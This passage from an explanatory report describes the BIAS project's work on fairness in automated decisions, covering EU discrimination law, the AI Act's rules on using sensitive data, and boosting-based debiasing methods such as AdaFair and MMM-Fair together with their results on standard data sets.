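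Roy and colleagues leave open whether an employer could lawfully make such a correction. Preferring women at the interview because they are women is, on the face of it, direct discrimination against men. EU law allows limited positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider individual reasons in favour of a male candidate. A program that applies a fixed ratio regardless of qualifications would very probably fail this test. Repairing the CV review is legally safer and also helps the women who would otherwise never reach the interview.

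Researchers cannot yet test such measures properly on real hiring data. Roy and colleagues found no public data set that records what happened to applicants at each stage, and most studies use artificial data instead.

### Too few people and too rigid categories

Checking every subgroup soon becomes impractical as the number of protected attributes grows. With k attributes that each have two values, there are 2^k subgroups, which means eight for three attributes and 1,024 for ten. Many of these subgroups will contain few people or none.

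Roy and colleagues illustrate this with the Adult data set, a standard set of about 45,000 records used to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. It contains 22,856 older white men, of whom about 8,600 earn more than that, and 555 young black women, of whom nine do. A classifier that predicted a low income for every young black woman would be right in 98 per cent of cases but wrong about all nine high earners. Such a large difference in frequency between two outcomes is called class imbalance, one of the problems Ntoutsi's group tried to solve with its algorithms.

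Small numbers are also a problem in court, because the statistical tests that the Court of Justice has used do not always reveal discrimination against a small minority. Engineers can generate artificial records to make up for missing data, but someone must first decide what a typical member of the subgroup is like, and that decision can reflect prejudice.

Lawyers and computer scientists also mean different things by a protected attribute. In a data set, "ethnic origin" is a fixed entry in a column. EU law uses the term "racial origin" but rejects the theory that separate human races exist, since its purpose is to stop people from treating others as if such races existed. The Court of Justice has protected people who do not have the attribute themselves. In *Coleman*, a mother complained that her employer had treated her worse because her son was disabled. A program that checks results by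 disability would have counted her as non-disabled and missed the problem.

Roy and colleagues suggest that people should supply their own labels where their identity matters, but that labels should reflect how others see them where the aim is to counter stereotypes. This would help with individual labels, but Vethman et al. (2025) report a broader criticism that subgroup fairness is a narrow, technical reading of an idea from Black feminist thought, because it leads mainly to new measures and algorithms. Crenshaw's work and the scholarship that followed it deal with social power, which dividing the data more finely does not explain.

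### Whether a program can apply the law

The risk Rosenhahn described, that helping one group will disadvantage another, grows with the number of groups. Roy and colleagues find little legal guidance on such trade-offs beyond a general balancing of rights. EU law protects some grounds more widely than others, but they doubt that legislators meant this as a ranking for direct trade-offs. Using it as one could set disadvantaged groups against each other.

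Wachter and colleagues consider this vagueness deliberate. EU law has no fixed threshold at which a difference between groups becomes unlawful. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, how serious the harm is and which statistics count as evidence, taking account of the country's history and politics. In Heinze's example, a judge would have to decide whether to compare the women and men who applied, those who were qualified or those in the local labour market, and each comparison could give a different result. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such decisions cannot and should not be automated, and that developers who fix a measure in code take over a choice that belongs to the courts.

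They propose that courts and companies routinely calculate "conditional demographic disparity". This measure compares a group's share of those rejected with its share of those accepted, among people who are alike in relevant respects such as qualifications. A judge would then interpret the figures.

This is a sensible division of labour, but the result still depends on which groups are compared. In the police example, women make up 40 per cent of both the flagged suspects and the others, so a comparison by sex shows no difference. White women make up 40 per cent of the flagged suspects and none of the others, but the statistic shows this only if someone chooses to examine white women as a group.

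### Permission to use sensitive data

Checking subgroups requires sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health, so the GDPR's restrictions on debiasing apply here too. Roy and colleagues saw a possible solution in Article 10(5) of the draft AI Act, which would allow the use of such data to detect and correct bias. The provision became law in 2024, but only for providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software.

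The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a extends the permission to use sensitive data for this purpose to providers of other AI systems and to organizations that only use a system, such as an employer that has bought recruitment software.

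Six conditions apply. Other data, including artificial or anonymized data, must be insufficient for the task. The company must restrict re-use of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonyms. It must also control and document who has access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends, and record why it needed the data. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked that such use remain strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports, and the final text requires this.

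The preamble to the amendments also states that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest. In 2020, Ntoutsi and colleagues had said only that this was arguable.

Article 4a does less for small subgroups, because permission to use data does not produce more records of young black women, and the ban on sharing makes it hard for several employers to combine their data. The extension also does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have that duty, but for recruitment software and similar systems it will apply only from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

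### The project's legal publications

The 2023 paper closely fits the aims of BIAS, but its February 2023 manuscript does not name a funder. The paper is on the same subject as Roy's 2022 conference talk and falls within the grant period listed in the foundation's database. The AIML research group's publication list ends in 2022, so it does not include the paper. L3S does not name Horstmann among the project's researchers.

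The lawyers' own publications are harder to trace. Heidelberg University's Institute for German and European Company and Commercial Law lists BIAS among Heinze's completed projects but links no publications to it. The university's library records more than 100 titles by Heinze, including an outline of AI law and an analysis of the AI Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative practices, but does not connect them with the project either. Roy and colleagues also cite a 2022 article by Caroline Gentgen-Barg on fairness measures from a legal perspective, published in a conference volume that Heinze edited. The joint paper is the clearest example of the project's legal institute and its computer scientists working on the same problem.

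## Debiasing methods and what their experiments showed

Ntoutsi's group built its main debiasing methods on boosting, a technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. A weak classifier can be as simple as a "decision stump", which applies a single test, such as whether someone works more than 40 hours a week. AdaBoost, the standard version, trains the stumps one after another. All training cases start with the same weight. After each round, the program raises the weight of the cases that the latest stump got wrong and lowers the weight of the others, so the misclassified cases count for more in training the next stump. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the stumps, with more accurate stumps given more weight.

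The size of the change depends on the stump's error. The program multiplies the weight of each wrongly classified case by e^α and that of every other case by e^(−α), where

α = ½ ln[(1 − error) / error]

If a stump misclassifies cases that carry 20 per cent of the total weight, α is 0.69. The weight of those cases doubles and the weight of the others halves, so the misclassified cases then carry half of the total. Engineers can use the same mechanism for debiasing by giving extra weight to mistakes about a disadvantaged group.

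Class imbalance makes it hard to tell whether such a correction has worked. In the Bank data set, which records a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, about 12 per cent of customers took out a savings deposit. A classifier that predicts "no" for everyone is therefore right in about 88 per cent of cases. It also satisfies equalized odds, because every group has a false negative rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero. Training a classifier for overall accuracy and equal error rates across groups can therefore make it more likely to reject the rare positive cases.

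Positive cases from a protected group are rarer still. Among the customers who took the deposit, those aged 26 to 59 outnumber younger and older ones by 23 to 1, so a classifier can get all the younger and older ones wrong with almost no loss of accuracy. Ntoutsi's group therefore also used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a classifier gets right, so a classifier that always predicts "no" scores only 50 per cent.

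### AdaFair: one protected attribute

*Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) describes AdaFair, a method that corrects for one protected attribute. The paper extends a 2019 version of the method and acknowledges support from BIAS.

After each round, AdaFair measures the gap between the two groups in the combined vote of all the stumps trained so far. It then multiplies the weight of each misclassified member of the disadvantaged group by 1 plus that gap. For example, if the combined vote misses 40 per cent of high-earning women and 10 per cent of high-earning men, each high-earning woman whom the latest stump misclassified receives an extra factor of 1.3. Engineers can choose to measure the gap by statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds.

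"Cumulative" in the title refers to using the combined vote. When Iosifidis and colleagues used only the latest stump's gap, the corrections swung back and forth from round to round. On Adult, the American income data, the gaps in the two error rates then summed to 78 percentage points more than with the cumulative version.

Boosting can also go on for too long, so after training, AdaFair keeps the number of stumps that gives the lowest sum of unfairness and balanced error on cases held back for this selection.

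The test used Adult, Bank, Compas (the Broward County records) and KDD census, a larger set of American income data in which only 6 per cent of people are high earners. The results are averages over ten random splits of each data set into a training half and a test half. On KDD census, AdaFair and another method by Krasanakis and colleagues both reduced the summed error gaps to 2 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for AdaBoost. But AdaFair recognized more than 65 per cent of the high earners in both groups, while the other method recognized fewer than 20 per cent because it reduced the gaps largely by classifying almost everyone as a low earner.

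On Adult, the rival method's gap was 2 points smaller, but AdaFair correctly identified 29 points more of the high-earning women. On Compas, where the two outcomes are about equally common, the rival method was slightly better on both fairness and balanced accuracy. AdaFair's advantage is thus largely confined to rare outcomes. On Bank, it correctly identified almost 29 points more of the customers who took the deposit than the next-best fairness method did, but 6 to 7 points fewer of those who did not. Because the second group is much larger, overall accuracy was about 2 points lower.

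For equal opportunity, AdaFair had no clear lead over FAE, an earlier method from the same group. *FAE* (Iosifidis, Fetahu and Ntoutsi, 2020) first draws balanced training samples, each containing all the positive cases of the protected group and equally many cases from each of the other three combinations of group and outcome. It then lowers the score that the disadvantaged group needs for a positive prediction until the groups' false negative rates match. On the Adult dataset, this reduced the gap in those rates from 11.9 points with AdaBoost to 1.5. Balancing only the outcomes raised it to 15.7, so correcting class imbalance does not by itself make a classifier fair.

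FAE applies different decision thresholds to women and men, which in Europe would raise the question of direct discrimination. It is also not strictly a BIAS product, because according to the acknowledgement the work was funded by NoBIAS and only "inspired by" BIAS.

### Several attributes at once

In *Multi-fairness under class-imbalance*, Roy, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2021) found that AdaFair, when trained on a single attribute, still discriminated heavily on others in the Bank and Compas datasets. Their own method handles several attributes together. Roy presented it at a conference in October 2022. In the acknowledgement, they credit BIAS with funding Roy's work.

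The method relies on a measure called Multi-Max Mistreatment (MMM), which is the largest gap in either error rate for any attribute:

MMM = max over all attributes of max(|gap in false negative rates|, |gap in false positive rates|)

If the largest gap is 6 percentage points for sex, 11 for race and 9 for age, MMM is 0.11. Taking the maximum prevents a good result on one attribute or one kind of error from hiding a bad result on another.

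Training works much as in AdaFair. After each round, the program calculates the gaps for every attribute in the combined vote. A misclassified person who belongs to several disadvantaged groups receives the extra weight for the largest relevant gap. For example, if the vote misclassifies high-earning women 20 percentage points more often than high-earning men, and high-earning non-white people 10 points more often than high-earning white people, a misclassified high-earning non-white woman receives a factor of 1.2.

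The program records the combined vote after each of 500 rounds, which gives 500 candidate classifiers. It scores each candidate on three objectives, where lower is better: the overall error, the difference between the error rates for positive and negative cases, and MMM.

| Candidate | Overall error | Difference between outcomes | MMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 rounds | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After 200 rounds | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
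| After 500 rounds | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The program first discards any candidate if another is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. The third candidate is discarded because the second is better on all three. The first stays because it has the lowest overall error. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

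The program then calculates how far each remaining candidate is from the worst value on each objective, and turns these distances into three weights w that add up to 1. It selects the candidate with the lowest sum of (1 − w) × objective. In the example, this sum is 0.50 for the first candidate and 0.21 for the second, so the program picks the second.

This selection is essential because boosting keeps raising the weight of cases that no stump classifies correctly, including errors in the data. Without the selection, the method had the lowest MMM of all on every data set, but its accuracy on Bank was 36 per cent.

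### Results on four data sets

Roy and colleagues compared their method with six others on Adult, Bank, Compas and Credit, which records whether Taiwanese credit card customers failed to pay. They again averaged their results over ten random half-and-half splits. In the table, the "worst-served group" is the protected group whose positive cases a method recognized least often, and the best rival is not always the same method.

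| Data set | MMM | Positive cases recognized in the worst-served group | Best rival | Overall accuracy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.05 | 79% | 65% | 81% | 86% |
| Bank | 0.08 | 72% | 69% | 81% | 91% |
| Credit | 0.01 | 65% | 59% | 74% | 82% |
| Compas | 0.04 | 63% | 60% | 66% | 68% |

The method had a lower MMM than all the competing methods on Adult, Credit and Compas. FairLearn did better on Bank, but it recognized only 21 per cent of the positive cases in its worst-served group, a pattern that class imbalance encourages.

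The gain is clearest on Adult, where the method identified 14 percentage points more of the high earners in the worst-served group and overall accuracy fell by 5 points. The case is weaker on Bank, where accuracy fell by 10 points, or about 2,000 more wrong predictions among 20,000 customers. A bank could reasonably have preferred a method by Kang and colleagues, which had a similar MMM on Bank, was only 3 points worse for the worst-served group and reached 89 per cent accuracy.

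The positive cases are high earners in Adult and customers who took a deposit in Bank, but people who failed to pay in Credit and people who reoffended in Compas. Recognizing more of the positive cases in Credit and Compas would lead a lender to refuse more applicants and a court to label more defendants high-risk. Those decisions may be accurate, but they do not serve the people affected better, so the table's results for Credit and Compas are not the same kind of success as those for Adult and Bank.

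### What the measure misses

MMM checks each attribute separately, so it can fail to detect the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues described. Suppose there are equal numbers of high-earning white men, white women, black men and black women. A classifier misses 30 per cent of the white men and of the black women, and 10 per cent of the white women and of the black men. Overall, it misses 20 per cent of the men, of the women, of the white people and of the black people. If the false positive rates are equal too, MMM is zero, although the classifier misses high-earning black women three times as often as high-earning black men.

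The weights do not solve this. In the earlier example, the non-white woman received a factor of 1.2 because of her sex, as a white woman would have, so her second disadvantage, being non-white, did not increase the factor.

Roy and colleagues avoided subgroups because it is often unclear how to define them and many contain too few people. The Adult dataset, for example, has only nine high-earning young black women. These reasons are sound, but without subgroups the method cannot detect the kind of intersectional discrimination that David Parris complained of.

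Users can specify how much each objective matters to them, and the program then picks the candidate on the Pareto front closest to these preferences. Roy and colleagues simulated four users, one who valued all three objectives equally and three who each cared about only one. The user who cared only about accuracy received a classifier about as accurate as the best rivals. Users therefore make the value judgement themselves, and they must also decide which attributes to protect.

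Freie Universität Berlin describes the computer scientists' goal as methods for several attributes with "provable convergence guarantees", meaning a mathematical proof that training settles on a solution. Iosifidis and colleagues derived an upper limit for AdaFair's error on its training data, but the evidence for several attributes is only experimental.

### Other technical work

The project page of Ntoutsi's group at Freie Universität Berlin lists further papers, not all of which BIAS funded. Rosenhahn co-authored one of them, *FairNN* (Hu, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2020), so it joins two of the project's computer science teams. *FairNN* argues that correcting the data is not enough, since a classifier can still pick up discriminatory patterns from what remains. One part of its neural network therefore compresses each person's data into a few numbers that should preserve the information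 but look alike for both groups. At the same time, the other part makes the prediction and incurs a penalty for unequal error rates.

On Adult, FairNN was the most accurate of the methods compared. Adding the compression step to the same kind of classifier reduced the error gaps by 8 per cent and raised the share of high-earning women it recognized by 14 per cent. Another method had smaller gaps but found far fewer high earners. The preprint names no funder, so only the group's list connects it with BIAS.

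The group also examined the data researchers use to test such methods. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) describe 15 public data sets that fairness researchers often use. Many are old, including Adult (1994), Credit (2005) and a popular German credit data set (1973–1975). They call for new data sets that cover discrimination on several grounds and more fields, including recruitment. The survey was among its journal's most cited papers of 2021–2022, according to AIML, the group's news page.

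The BIAS experiments have these limits too. They compare methods on the same old records and do not show what would happen to today's applicants. For the Bank dataset, the researchers treated married people as a protected group, although the EU directives do not list marital status as a ground of discrimination.

Other papers on the list deal with sorting students into fair groups of limited size, networks that learn several predictions at once, and data that change over time. Two present explanation methods. One explains why a program classified a text as it did, and the other looks for a series of changes that would have led to a different decision.

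### Later versions and use in practice

The multi-attribute method is available in MMM-Fair, a free software package. *MMM-fair* (2025), by Swati, Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, extends the method from error rates to other fairness measures, including statistical parity. Users can see how subgroups are represented in their data, compare candidate models on a chart of the Pareto front and run the program through a chat window. A language model can explain the charts but does not calculate the results.

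The package still combines the unfairness for each attribute during training. It handles only data in tables and suits small to medium-sized analyses. Swati and Panagiotou report that it reduces disparities without loss of accuracy, but they give no figures. They had not yet carried out usability studies. They acknowledge two EU projects, MAMMOth and STELAR. The MMM-Fair package's page, *A multi-objective multi-fairness boosting classifier*, also names BIAS. The package still includes the original algorithm, but the recommended version is newer and uses a different kind of boosting.

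MAMMOth, which ran from November 2022 to October 2025, took over much of this research. CORDIS's *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems* lists the 2023 comparison of law and machine learning among MAMMOth's publications, which makes it harder to credit that paper to BIAS alone. MAMMOth produced the MAI-BIAS toolkit. The toolkit's guide to loading classifiers, *Models*, recommends MMM-Fair for boosting, and MAMMOth's *Our Analysis* shows that the toolkit can check subgroups such as black women.

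The sources cited here describe pilots, but no bank, employer or court that relies on AdaFair or MMM-Fair for real decisions. MAMMOth designed its tools for credit scoring, face verification and academic citations, according to AIoDP's *MAMMOth*, and CORDIS lists a report on applying them in three pilots. Ntoutsi's university in Munich (UniBw, 2025) says that the project applied its methods to finance and identity verification, but does not specify which methods were used in each area. MMM-Fair cannot process face images, so credit scoring is its most plausible use.

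Other researchers have since focused more on subgroups. In one *APFEx* (2025) test, a version that treated attributes separately reached 75 per cent accuracy but still had a bias score of 0.54, which supports the objection to MMM. *MIFair* (2026), which cites AdaFair, covers subgroups and decisions with more than two possible outcomes, an extension that Roy and colleagues had planned. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) offers a guarantee for subgroups, but only on the training data.

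The French banking supervisor, ACPR (2026), holds that financial firms cannot entirely standardize their fairness measures, thresholds and debiasing methods, and must adapt them to the use and the data. A lender that adopted MMM-Fair would still have to choose a point on the Pareto front and justify that choice.
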